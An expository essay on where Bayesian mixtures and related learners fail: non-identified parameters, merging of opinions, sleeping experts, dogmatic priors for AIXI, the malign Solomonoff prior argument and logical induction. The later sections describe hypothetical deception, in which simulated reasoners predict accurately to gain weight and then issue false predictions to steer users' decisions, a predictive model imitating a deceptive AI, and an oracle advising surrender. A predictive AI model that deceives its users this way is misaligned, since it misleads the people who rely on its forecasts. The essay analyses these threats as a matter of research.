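Suppose a thermometer in a tank of liquid at constant temperature is always off by the same unknown amount, and there is no other thermometer to compare it with. The readings reveal only the sum of the true temperature and the error. After a million readings, we know this sum is almost exactly 20 degrees. But a temperature of 20 with no error predicts the same readings as a temperature of 18 with an error of 2, so the readings don't change the ratio of the two hypotheses' weights.

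Two statisticians start with the same bell-shaped prior for the temperature, with a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 3. The first trusts the thermometer more and gives its error a standard deviation of 1, while the second gives it 3. Even with unlimited readings, their estimates stay apart, at 19.5 degrees for the first and 17.5 for the second.

Both statisticians learned something about the temperature, since their estimates rose from 15. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that data can be informative about a non-identified parameter through its prior connection to an identified one. Here the connection is each statistician's belief about how the true temperature relates to the reading. Similarly, if every component assigned a higher probability to a wet day at the modern airport given a wet prehistoric afternoon, tomorrow's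 weather would change the probability each assigns to rain on that afternoon. But the size and direction of that change would depend on an assumption that nobody could check.

*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) divides a prior into an updatable part, which concerns the distribution of the observed data, and a non-updatable part, which concerns the underlying structure given that distribution. For the thermometer, the updatable part is the belief about the sum of temperature and error, and the non-updatable part is the belief about how to divide that sum between the two.

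Data often narrow a parameter to a range without settling where in the range it lies. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and its maker guarantees an error of at most 2 degrees, the true temperature must be between 18 and 22. Economists call such a range the identified set. According to *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012), enough data will confine the posterior to this set, but the posterior's shape within the set depends on the prior however large the sample grows.

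*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) explains that when a macroeconomic model identifies only a set of parameter values, the policy a Bayesian chooses from a single prior depends on the part of the prior that even unlimited data cannot revise. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) reports that economists who replaced the single prior with a whole class of priors found that, in some applications, much of the apparent information in the posterior came from this part. The prior has less influence when the data confine the estimates to a narrow range, as in the paper's own model of the oil market, where the prior had little influence on the estimated effects of a supply shock.

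A vague prior doesn't solve the problem. The statistician Simpson notes that being vague about part of a model amounts to assuming that the data will be strong enough to resolve it. That assumption is false by definition when the question is unsettled.

### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that people who share enough evidence will, in one sense, come to agree. Let P and Q be two forecasters' probabilities over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that Q gives zero probability to every event to which P gives zero. If both forecasters update by Bayes' rule after each observation, their largest disagreement about the probability of any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 according to Q (QuantEcon, *Merging of Opinions*). If the condition also holds with P and Q exchanged, the conclusion has probability 1 according to both. *The Role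 of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) summarises the two-way condition as agreement "on what events are possible".

The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the data so far. Under the theorem's condition, this ratio converges to a positive number, so further data eventually hardly change it. The forecasters must then be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next.

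QuantEcon illustrates the theorem with a sceptic who initially gives heads a probability of 0.11 and an optimist who gives it 0.89. After n tosses of the same coin, their probabilities for the next toss differ by 7/(n + 9), which is 0.014 after 500 tosses. Agreement about the entire future takes much longer. In 80 simulated runs, with coins drawn from the sceptic's prior, the largest disagreement about any future event averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. If one forecaster is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 and the other is certain that it is 0.75, their forecasts never merge, because each rules out the long-run frequency that the other expects.

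A mixture automatically meets the condition for each component with positive weight, because any event with zero probability under the mixture also has zero probability under that component. So if B describes the world correctly, the mixture's forecasts will merge with B's even if B has a weight of only 0.1. A may keep forecasting worse than B until it loses its weight, or A's forecasts may become like B's. In the second case, the mixture comes to predict the weather as well as B does, while A keeps the weight it had when the two became indistinguishable.

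The theorem covers only forecasts of future observations. If two components make identical forecasts, those forecasts have already merged, even if one component assigns probability 0.99 to rain on the ancient afternoon and the other assigns 0.2. The theorem doesn't limit how far apart these two probabilities can be, because that afternoon isn't part of the sequence to be observed.

Claims about an endless future need more care, because they do concern the sequence. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, consider a signal that has been 1 in every period so far. This fits the law "always 1" and also the law "1 until period t, then 0" for every t still to come. Suppose "always 1" has a prior weight of 0.1 and the other 0.9 is divided among the rival laws, with half going to a switch after the first period, a quarter to a switch after the second, and so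 on. Eleven 1s in a row refute the first ten rivals and raise the weight of "always 1" to 0.991. But the ratio between its weight and that of "1 until period one million, then 0" stays the same until period one million and one.

The rise depends on countable additivity, the assumption that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. Pomatto and Sandroni prove that anyone who drops this assumption must remain open to at least one lasting doubt. Such a person may never become nearly sure that nature follows any law or, if it does, which law it follows. Even so, enough patterned data will make that person confident about any finite stretch of the future, such as the next thousand periods.

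### Regret bounds and experts who abstain

The field of online learning does not assume that any component describes the world correctly. It looks for guarantees that hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary. The components are usually called experts. Each forecast incurs a loss, and an aggregator's regret towards an expert is the aggregator's total loss minus the expert's.

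*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes a standard method, exponential weights, in which each expert's weight is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−ηL). Here L is the expert's total loss so far, and η is a learning rate that controls how fast the weights respond. If η is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the expert gave to what happened, this is Bayes' rule again.

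The guarantee for this case takes two lines to prove. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of outcomes is a sum that includes w·Pi, where w is expert i's prior weight and Pi is its probability for the sequence, so the mixture's probability is at least w·Pi. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

mixture's total loss ≤ expert i's total loss + ln(1/w).

If a component has a prior weight of 0.1, the mixture's regret relative to it is at most ln(10) ≈ 2.3, however many rounds there are. This equals the loss from assigning a probability of 0.1 to a single event that then happens. In the example where A was 1% worse on each of 1,000 observations, A's total loss was 10 higher than that of the rest, but the mixture's was only 2.3 higher, even though A began with 90% of the weight. If M experts start with equal weights, the bound is ln(M).

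So a heavily skewed prior does limited damage to scored forecasts. But the bound covers only losses, so a mixture can have almost no regret even when its belief about ancient rain is determined entirely by A's prior weight.

*Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) extended these methods to experts that are sometimes "asleep", meaning they abstain, and otherwise "awake". In one example, sorting news articles by topic, each expert responds to a particular word and abstains if the article doesn't contain it. The algorithm averages the forecasts of the awake experts, with weights rescaled to sum to one. When the outcome arrives, it uses Bayes' rule to move weight among the awake experts, keeping their combined weight the same, and leaves the sleeping experts' weights unchanged. The bound for a single expert is still ln(1/w), but it covers only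 the rounds when that expert was awake.

This makes sense for news articles, since an expert on the word "hockey" shouldn't lose weight for making no forecast about an article on banking. *MetaCURL* (2024) describes how to get the same protection from an ordinary algorithm by using the awake experts' combined forecast for any expert that is asleep. The sleeping expert then does exactly as well as the group, so its weight doesn't change. A component that is always awake could similarly protect its weight by copying the rest of the mixture's forecast.

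The arrangement also lets a component keep its weight by answering only questions that can't be scored. Suppose A has a weight of 0.9, sleeps through every question about tomorrow's weather, and wakes for the one about the ancient afternoon. Even if the others forecast the weather very well for years, the algorithm only redistributes weight among them, so their combined share stays at 0.1. When A wakes and gives ancient rain a probability of 0.99, the mixture gives it 0.911, exactly as it would have on the first day. The regret bounds all still hold, because the mixture followed the other experts on every question that could be scored.

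An expert with little weight can gain the same control if the others are asleep. Suppose an expert with a weight of 0.01 assigns ancient rain a probability of 0.99, and the only other expert awake has a weight of 0.001. The first expert then has 91% of the active weight. A careful forecaster who abstains on unanswerable questions therefore leaves the mixture's belief to the experts who guess.

*Online Learning* (2019) mentions that experts who haven't joined yet can also be treated as sleeping. If a designer reserves a weight of 0.9 for a model that will arrive next year, the model will still have that weight when it arrives, however well the existing experts do in the meantime.

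### Weight that a component deserves

People constantly rely on prior advantages that evidence cannot remove. In *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, Huemer compares two hypotheses: that he is a normal person living in the early twenty-first century, and that he is a brain in a vat receiving a perfect simulation of such a life. Both predict the same experiences, so no experience can change the ratio of their weights. It is still reasonable to believe the first and reject the second, and only the prior can justify that.

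His other example is Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. A hundred green shamrocks fit "all shamrocks are green" and "all shamrocks are grue" equally well. With equal priors, a mixture of these two hypotheses would give the next shamrock an even chance of being blue, so a sensible mixture has to privilege the first hypothesis heavily.

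Huemer argues that any rule for learning from evidence either gives the same results as some choice of prior or violates the laws of probability. A designer who gives all components equal weights is therefore also making a choice that evidence didn't determine. *Inductive Logic* lists considerations that could justify unequal weights, such as how simple a hypothesis is, whether it is ad hoc, and whether it offers a reasonable causal mechanism.

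Philosophers disagree about how binding such considerations are. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they have no grounds for calling A's weight of 0.9 deserved or undeserved. Objective Bayesians want probability spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to do otherwise. *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes judging priors by whether the beliefs they lead to converge to the truth, and argues that this is crucial to justifying Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. It's hard to see how that standard could help choose between two hypotheses that always predict the same observations, since a prior that leads to the truth if one is correct leads away from it if the other is.

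Even if simplicity deserves extra weight, it may not support A's particular answer. The green and grue hypotheses differ in simplicity because of what they imply about unobserved shamrocks. A mixture, however, gives a single weight to each whole component, so A may deserve 0.9 because its weather model is elegant, even though its answer about the ancient afternoon contributes nothing to that elegance.

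A designer can test for this by imagining a twin of A that makes the same weather forecasts but assigns ancient rain a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99. If the twin would be more complicated or more ad hoc, there is some reason to give A's answer extra weight. If the twin would be just as simple, it should have the same prior as A. Splitting the 0.9 equally between them lowers the mixture's probability for ancient rain from 0.911 to 0.47.

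## Components that match the evidence and differ elsewhere

A designer has to imagine component A's twin, which makes the same weather forecasts but disagrees with A about ancient rain. Some mixtures already contain every such twin because they include every hypothesis a computer can run. Two arguments suggest a bad component could dominate such a mixture. One is a theorem about an agent that never tests the belief that controls its actions. The other, which is unproved, is that some simple hypotheses contain reasoners who would predict well to gain weight in the mixture and then mislead whoever relied on them.

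### A mixture of every program

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s, is a Bayesian mixture whose components are all the programs for a chosen computer. As *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out, the prior probability of a string of bits x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

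Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so the mixture favours simple hypotheses. If x is the string observed so far, the probability of the next bit is the probability of x followed by that bit, divided by the probability of x. Suppose only two programs fit the data after 0101: a 10-bit program that continues with 0 and a 13-bit program that continues with 1. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 0.89.

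The chosen computer is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice matters because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. But a translator of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so the shortest programs for the same output differ in length by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) recounts that if the bits follow a deterministic computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for the sequence. Changing the machine therefore adds only a bounded number of errors. The bound can still be large, and if the shortest program is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be right.

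A computer can approximate M but can't calculate it exactly. The usual defence of choosing a machine arbitrarily is that mixtures built on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that M's incomputability weakens this defence, because computable approximations of these mixtures don't always come to agree.

### The dogmatic prior

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, uses a mixture of this kind to choose actions. At each step it acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each component is a computable environment that gives probabilities for the observations and rewards that follow any sequence of actions. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture, with later rewards discounted. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this is optimal in the sense that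 no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, although other agents do better in particular environments.

Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of that prior can determine which actions are best. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and a universal mixture gives every computable environment some weight. For any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ, and any small positive number ε, there is another universal mixture, ξ′, under which the best action is always the one π prescribes, for as long as ξ expects π to earn more than ε. Expected reward runs from 0, for no reward ever again, to 1, for the maximum reward at every step. They call the prior behind ξ′ dogmatic.

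The proof constructs an environment ν that gives observations and rewards the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π. After the agent first deviates from π, the reward in ν is always zero. The new mixture, ξ′, gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, which normalize to 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Since π is computable, ν is among the environments the mixture must cover, and every other environment keeps some weight through ξ, so ξ′ is a legitimate universal mixture.

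While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights stays frozen. The weight of ν is 1/(1 + ε) at the start and still 1/(1 + ε) after a million steps. The two components also agree on what the agent will earn by continuing to follow π. They disagree about deviating, which earns nothing according to ν and at most 1 according to ξ. The mixture's expected reward for deviating is therefore at most

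(1/(1 + ε)) × 0 + (ε/(1 + ε)) × 1 = ε/(1 + ε),

which is less than ε. If following π promises more than ε, the agent follows π.

With ε = 0.1, ν has a weight of 0.909 and deviating from π is worth at most 0.091. For example, suppose an agent has two slot machines and π is "always play the left one". The left machine pays out 20% of the time and the right one 90%. After a long run on the left, the agent expects to earn about 0.2 by staying, so it never tries the right machine. It will stay on the left unless its expected earnings there fall to 0.1 or below.

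In the linear pool, ν has w = 0.909 and is certain that any deviation leads to zero reward forever. The mixture therefore gives that claim a probability of at least 0.909, whatever ξ predicts. Unlike the claim about the ancient afternoon, this one is easy to test. A single payout from the right machine would reduce ν's weight to zero, because ν gives that payout no probability. But the agent uses the mixture to decide whether to run the test, and under the mixture the test looks like a terrible bet, so the agent doesn't run it and the question stays unsettled.

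### Why a predictor escapes and an agent does not

A pure predictor can't avoid evidence in this way. The next bit arrives whatever it predicted, so a component that forecasts badly loses weight. The regret bound for Bayesian mixtures limits how much loss a rival component can cause. If ξ has a weight of ε/(1 + ε), the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds ξ's by at most the logarithm of (1 + ε)/ε.

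| ε | Weight of ν | Most that deviating can be worth to the agent | Most extra loss to a pure predictor, over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 | 4.6 |

The same prior that adds 2.4 units to a predictor's loss over its whole existence can make an agent lose most of its reward at every step, even when the agent's task is to predict. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average, which is well above ε. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about that policy, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while tossing a coin would get half. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so it can come to expect that its next answer will be marked wrong and still give that answer. If it cared only about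 the next reward, threats about the future could not affect it, and it would predict well.

Dogmatic priors are hard to exclude by requiring a natural universal machine, because naturalness is hard to define. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt looked for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and failed because no such distribution exists. Limiting the length of the translators between machines doesn't help much either. For ε = 0.1, the dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with at most 4 extra bits. In the other direction, the translator's length depends mainly on how many bits are needed to describe the original machine and π, so enforcing a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds few bits. Any such limit must also be measured from a reference machine, and choosing that machine raises the same problem.

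A dogmatic prior can distort an evaluation as well as an agent. Legg-Hutter intelligence, a proposed measure of general ability, scores a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different universal prior. If the measure itself uses a dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An evaluator who chooses the prior can therefore make almost any policy look intelligent.

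The theorem applies to Bayesian agents in general, not only to AIXI, if the designer may redistribute the prior weight freely and the environments respond to actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extended the proof to mixtures that don't contain themselves as a component, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes deviation. One exception is a class of environments from which an agent can always recover, provided the agent looks further and further ahead as time passes. Permanent punishment is impossible there, and the Bayesian agent's rewards approach the best achievable.

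However, the theorem says only that bad priors exist. It doesn't show that a designer who chose an ordinary machine would get one.

### Testing the threat anyway

*From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as deciding implicitly how much to explore, since it tries an action whenever the expected benefit of what it might learn is large enough. Under a dogmatic prior, AIXI may not explore at all. The remedy is to make the agent explore for reasons that don't depend on its expected reward.

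Leike describes two ways to make an agent explore. BayesExp, an agent due to Tor Lattimore, starts an exploration phase whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and this threshold falls towards zero over time. Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. With ε = 0.1, about one pick in eleven would come from ξ, and in some of those environments the right-hand slot machine would be the better choice. The chance that none of 50 picks comes from ξ is below 1%. Leike proves that the expected reward of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy available.

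The guarantee has a loophole, because it compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent now is. An agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal if nothing better is possible there. An agent also has to keep exploring forever, because an option that was worthless may become valuable. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If ν happened to be true, the agent would lose everything in a single test. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proposes handing the exploration to a human or other mentor, which leaves someone with a different prior to judge which tests are safe.

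### The malign prior argument

Leike and Hutter built their bad component by hand. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior might contain bad components that nobody had put there, even when people used it only for prediction. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) developed the argument with the example of predicting what a particular person will type next. One program that does this simulates the person. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and outputs what the person types. A third simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and outputs what they report. The prior gives longer programs less weight but ignores running time, so there is no extra penalty for simulating an entire universe if its laws are simple.

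The argument needs roughly five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate a universe in which reasoners with goals evolve.
2. Some of these reasoners want to influence other universes, and realise that people there may be making decisions with the Solomonoff prior.
3. They can control whatever part of their universe their program copies to its output.
4. They can predict the user's observations well enough for their program to survive the evidence.
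5. Their program is about as short as the plain program, which describes the user's universe and where in it the observations come from, or shorter.

If all five hold, the reasoners' program has a large share of the posterior weight when the user faces an important decision. The reasoners can then give a false prediction that leads the user to act as the reasoners wish.

The argument depends most on the fifth premise, because a small difference in program length makes an enormous difference in weight. The reasoners' program controls the prediction if it is 10 bits shorter than the plain one, which gives it 1,024 times the weight, but hardly affects the prediction if it is 10 bits longer, which gives it about a thousandth of the weight. More data won't change that ratio as long as both programs predict the same observations.

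Xu notes that programmers have written the Game of Life, a simple grid of cells with rich behaviour, in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. He estimates that adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output might bring the total to 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. But the program must also reproduce the user's observations, which Xu guesses contain about a million bytes of information. The plain program has to specify which planet, sensor and moment the observations come from, whereas the reasoners can work this out by looking for places where someone is using the prior for something important.

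Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours the reasoners' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the other cases would save the reasoners 30 to 40 bits, a factor of between a billion and a trillion in weight. Xu makes clear that these figures are guesses, and an error of a few dozen bits would completely change the conclusion.

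Wei Dai's reply to an earlier critique avoids some of the guesswork. He assumes that both universes have the same laws and differ only in their starting conditions. Describing a planet in one universe should then take about as many bits as describing a detailed physical replica of it in the other. If an advanced civilisation makes a trillion replicas, together they have far more weight than the original. This version depends on such civilisations being common and wanting to make replicas.

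### What a false prediction costs

One objection is that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes this point in defence of a proposed Bayesian AI that would explain the world without pursuing goals. Adding just 10 bits of hidden instructions to a theory would divide its prior by 1,024, and the additions would probably also make its predictions worse, which would reduce its weight further.

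Xu answers that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and that universe's inhabitants decide to cheat without the program instructing them to. In Pomatto and Sandroni's example, the law "1 until period t, then 0", someone has to write in the date t, whereas here the reasoners choose the date themselves. Xu's answer seems right for programs that simulate universes. But the proposed AI would build its theories from causal variables with a few direct links between them, and in that format it may be much harder to get reasoners without writing them in explicitly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* itself calls for more research on the threat.

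If the question is later settled, a false prediction lowers a component's weight, though perhaps not by enough. Suppose the reasoners' program starts with a 10-bit advantage over the plain program, or odds of 1,024 to 1. A government asks whether a plan will succeed. The plain program correctly gives success a probability of 0.1, and the reasoners give it 0.99. The mixture's probability is 0.989, and the plan fails. The odds drop to about 11 to 1, which leaves the reasoners with 92% of the weight. They could therefore cause a second disastrous decision with another false prediction of the same size before their share fell to 11%.

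The error bounds for Solomonoff induction still hold in this scenario. They limit the total loss, but not when the errors happen or how much depends on them. The reasoners lose nothing by making a false prediction about a question that is never settled.

### Could the reasoners do it?

The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. In the standard set-up, a program writes its output to a tape that nothing in the simulated universe can read. The inhabitants can't see which of their actions, if any, affect the output, or whether a given action writes a 0 or a 1. They might guess that the program reads some conspicuous location, but the rule for writing output is independent of the laws they live under. Xu replies that they can try many likely locations at once, and that the plain program also needs bits to single out one sensor in a vast universe. Again, nobody knows whether singling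 out a deliberate signal takes fewer bits than singling out an ordinary camera.

The fourth premise requires the reasoners to model another universe in enough detail to reproduce a camera feed or a person's typing, which takes a huge amount of computation. The prior doesn't penalize running time, but the computation uses resources that the reasoners could use for something else. Xu replies that committing many resources once might give them influence over many universes, so they could still find it worthwhile.

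A deeper difficulty is that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so reasoners in a computable universe can't run it or simulate anyone who does. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but those people would want answers quickly and would probably favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe before producing its first useful bit is extremely slow, so it would get little weight. The reasoners' influence would then be mostly limited to a prior that nobody uses. Defenders can answer that people can often predict what a process will rely on without being able to run it, as an adviser may do with a government. How far this applies to the Solomonoff prior is an open question.

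A designer could also penalise slow programs. The speed prior reduces a program's weight according to the logarithm of its running time, which should count against programs that have to run until life evolves. Xu mentions that Evan Hubinger has argued this may not be enough, because a fast program can search for and run another program that has goals. A simpler measure is to allow only programs below a fixed length and running time. A commenter on Cole Wyeth's 2025 post about the argument notes that the usual error bounds would still hold. Another commenter replies that the time limit would also exclude an exact simulation of our universe, so the winning program would be some efficient shortcut, possibly with aims of its own.

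Reasoners in different universes might also want different things and cancel out each other's influence. Xu answers that the simplest universe may have far more weight than the others, or that the reasoners could agree to take turns. People might remove the reasoners' advantage by basing the choice of machine on precise historical data, so that outsiders couldn't easily predict which version of the prior people would use. But this assumes that simulating detailed histories takes a lot of computation in every universe.

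### Whether the mixture is making a mistake

Some critics accept that the mixture would take such hypotheses seriously but deny that this is a problem. If short descriptions favour the view that we live in a simulation, perhaps we should believe it and take account of what the simulators might do. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) says he used to hold this view. He had thought that an ideal reasoner's beliefs should follow the evidence, so a hypothesis could not count as an attack on the reasoner merely because it was plausible.

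He changed his mind because of a particular flaw in Solomonoff induction. Its hypotheses are about a stream of data, and it doesn't assume that a computer inside the universe is processing that stream. Without that assumption, the data might equally have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so it takes many bits to explain why they come from a sensor attached to a thinking machine. The hypothesis of a universe full of simulators explains this in fewer bits, because simulators would be interested in machines that make decisions. People don't find it surprising that their observations come from someone who is thinking, so they have no reason to favor the simulator hypothesis for explaining it.

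A reviewer of Xu's post identifies the same cause but is more pessimistic. The reviewer argues that the problem would affect any sufficiently powerful AI that prefers simple explanations, describes the world only through its own inputs and outputs, and can reason about what other civilisations would do. Penalising slow programs would then not help, since a fast reasoner could work out, without simulating the simulators, that they probably exist. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the universe it predicts. This version was designed to help agents predict one another, and it is unclear whether it would also remove the simulators' advantage.

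Despite changing his mind, Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other universes and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. He also argues that the hypothesis should lose weight in the long run. Moments that are simple to pick out become rarer, and each one that passes without interference is evidence against simulators who were expected to interfere. But this could take many years, and the first important decisions may come sooner.

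Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the argument without description lengths. In his story, people ask an honest and extremely capable oracle whether, in ten years, their president will approve of having fought a neighbouring alien civilisation or of having given in to its demands. By ordinary reasoning, war would turn out better. But the oracle reasons that simulating only itself and its observations would take little compute, so there may be millions of simulated oracles facing this question for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers control what it will observe. It also concludes that these makers are more likely to share the aliens' values, so it predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

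The oracle is trying to be accurate, and all its evidence fits both hypotheses. Matolcsi identifies two problems. The people affected have much less reason than the oracle to think that they are simulated, since a simulation of the oracle that used little compute would leave them out. They also asked for a probability when they should have asked about expected value, because a decision matters far more if it is real. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, but a real decision affects a million times as much as a simulated one. The real case then accounts for 99.9% of what is at stake, so the advice should be based almost entirely on it, even though the oracle's probability that it is simulated stays at 99.9%.

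Matolcsi replaces the comparison of description lengths with a claim about how many simulations exist. This makes the argument easier to follow, but the new claim is no easier to check. He thinks the whole issue probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term.

Whether a prior is malign may also depend on who is using it and for what. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one commenter proposes calling a simulator malign relative to a particular agent if that agent thinks it is more likely to be in the simulator's world than in the real one. The simulator will try to influence the agent only if the agent would react, so an agent known to ignore such threats might never face them. Another participant objects that an agent can't disregard its own beliefs, because it needs some model of the situation to decide what to do, and that model comes from the prior. The first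 commenter's proposal would need a worked-out theory of how an agent's choices affect the simulations others make of it, which nobody in the exchange supplies. The setting also matters in simpler ways. Outsiders have little reason to interfere with a forecast on which nothing depends, and their universe may have a much longer description on a different universal machine.

### From ideal mixtures to trained networks

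The dogmatic prior result and the error bounds for prediction are theorems, but the malign prior argument is a conjecture, and most of its premises are about how civilisations in other universes would behave. Even the comparison of lengths in the fifth premise can't be settled by calculation, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that produces given data.

Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to a neural network's implicit prior, the preference for some functions over others that training builds in. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano holds that fitting a network uses a "wrong" prior, which makes networks generalise in ways that people wouldn't endorse, and that this is a problem for AI alignment. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* supplies a possible link by interpreting language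 models as approximations to the ideal mixture. But an approximation may leave out the components that cause the trouble. A network does a limited amount of computation for each prediction, so it can't simulate a universe until life evolves there. It could at most reason about simulators, as Matolcsi's oracle does.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a related problem that doesn't require another universe. Suppose people ask a predictive model to continue a document, dated one year from now, that presents a full solution to AI alignment. The model may assign the highest probability to the author being a deceptive AI that wrote the document to manipulate its readers, and so predict what that AI would write. Even a rough prediction of such text could be dangerous.

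None of these works reports a trained network whose predictions came from simulated reasoners trying to gain influence. The part of the argument that applies most easily to trained networks is the much weaker claim that several functions can fit the training data equally well but disagree on other inputs, and that the network's implicit prior then determines which one it learns.

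## Logical induction, where one trader can set the price of an undecidable sentence

Bayesian mixtures assume that the reasoner knows everything its hypotheses imply. Someone who knows the definition of π but hasn't calculated its 87,653rd digit has a different kind of uncertainty, which only more calculation would remove. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities as proofs come in.

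A designer can add a single trader to this market to choose where the price of an undecidable sentence ends up. The price of the continuum hypothesis, for example, could converge to 0.9, 0.01 or any other fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The market is still a logical inductor, so no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profit from it. The researcher Sam Eisenstat devised this construction.

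### Sentences as shares

Each sentence has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the market's probability that the sentence is true. A program called a deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, it might publish every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

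A trader is a program that places orders each day after seeing all prices up to and including that day's. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the price. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above would leave the market with no stable price. A trader whose orders change continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price.

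If no proof ever settles a sentence, it isn't obvious what a share in it is worth. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that a market that paid out only on proofs would just forecast provability. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings in every world that remains plausible. A world labels every sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if its labels respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every theorem published by then true. So on every day, an undecidable sentence φ is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

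This lets traders profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of another undecidable sentence, ψ, at 30 cents, for a total of $5. If the deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 0.5 forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk a limited sum before the proof appeared and gain 50 cents a day afterwards. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains that many other properties follow from this one condition, including that logical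 inductors learn to predict theorems before the deductive process reaches them.

### Where the price settles

The price of an undecidable sentence φ converges even though no payout corrects it. Suppose the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6. A trader could buy one share whenever the price was low and sell it whenever the price was high. Every round trip would earn at least 20 cents in every world, and the trader would never hold more than one share, so its risk would stay small while its profit grew without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so the price must converge.

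The price of φ must converge to 1 if φ is provable, since otherwise a trader could keep buying a sure dollar for less, and to 0 if φ is refutable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if φ is undecidable, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. They consider a trader that spends 50 cents on one share when the price falls below 1/2, 25 cents on another when it falls below 1/4, and so on. If the price went to 0, this trader would acquire an unlimited number of shares for one dollar in total, and each share would be worth a dollar in the plausible worlds where φ is true.

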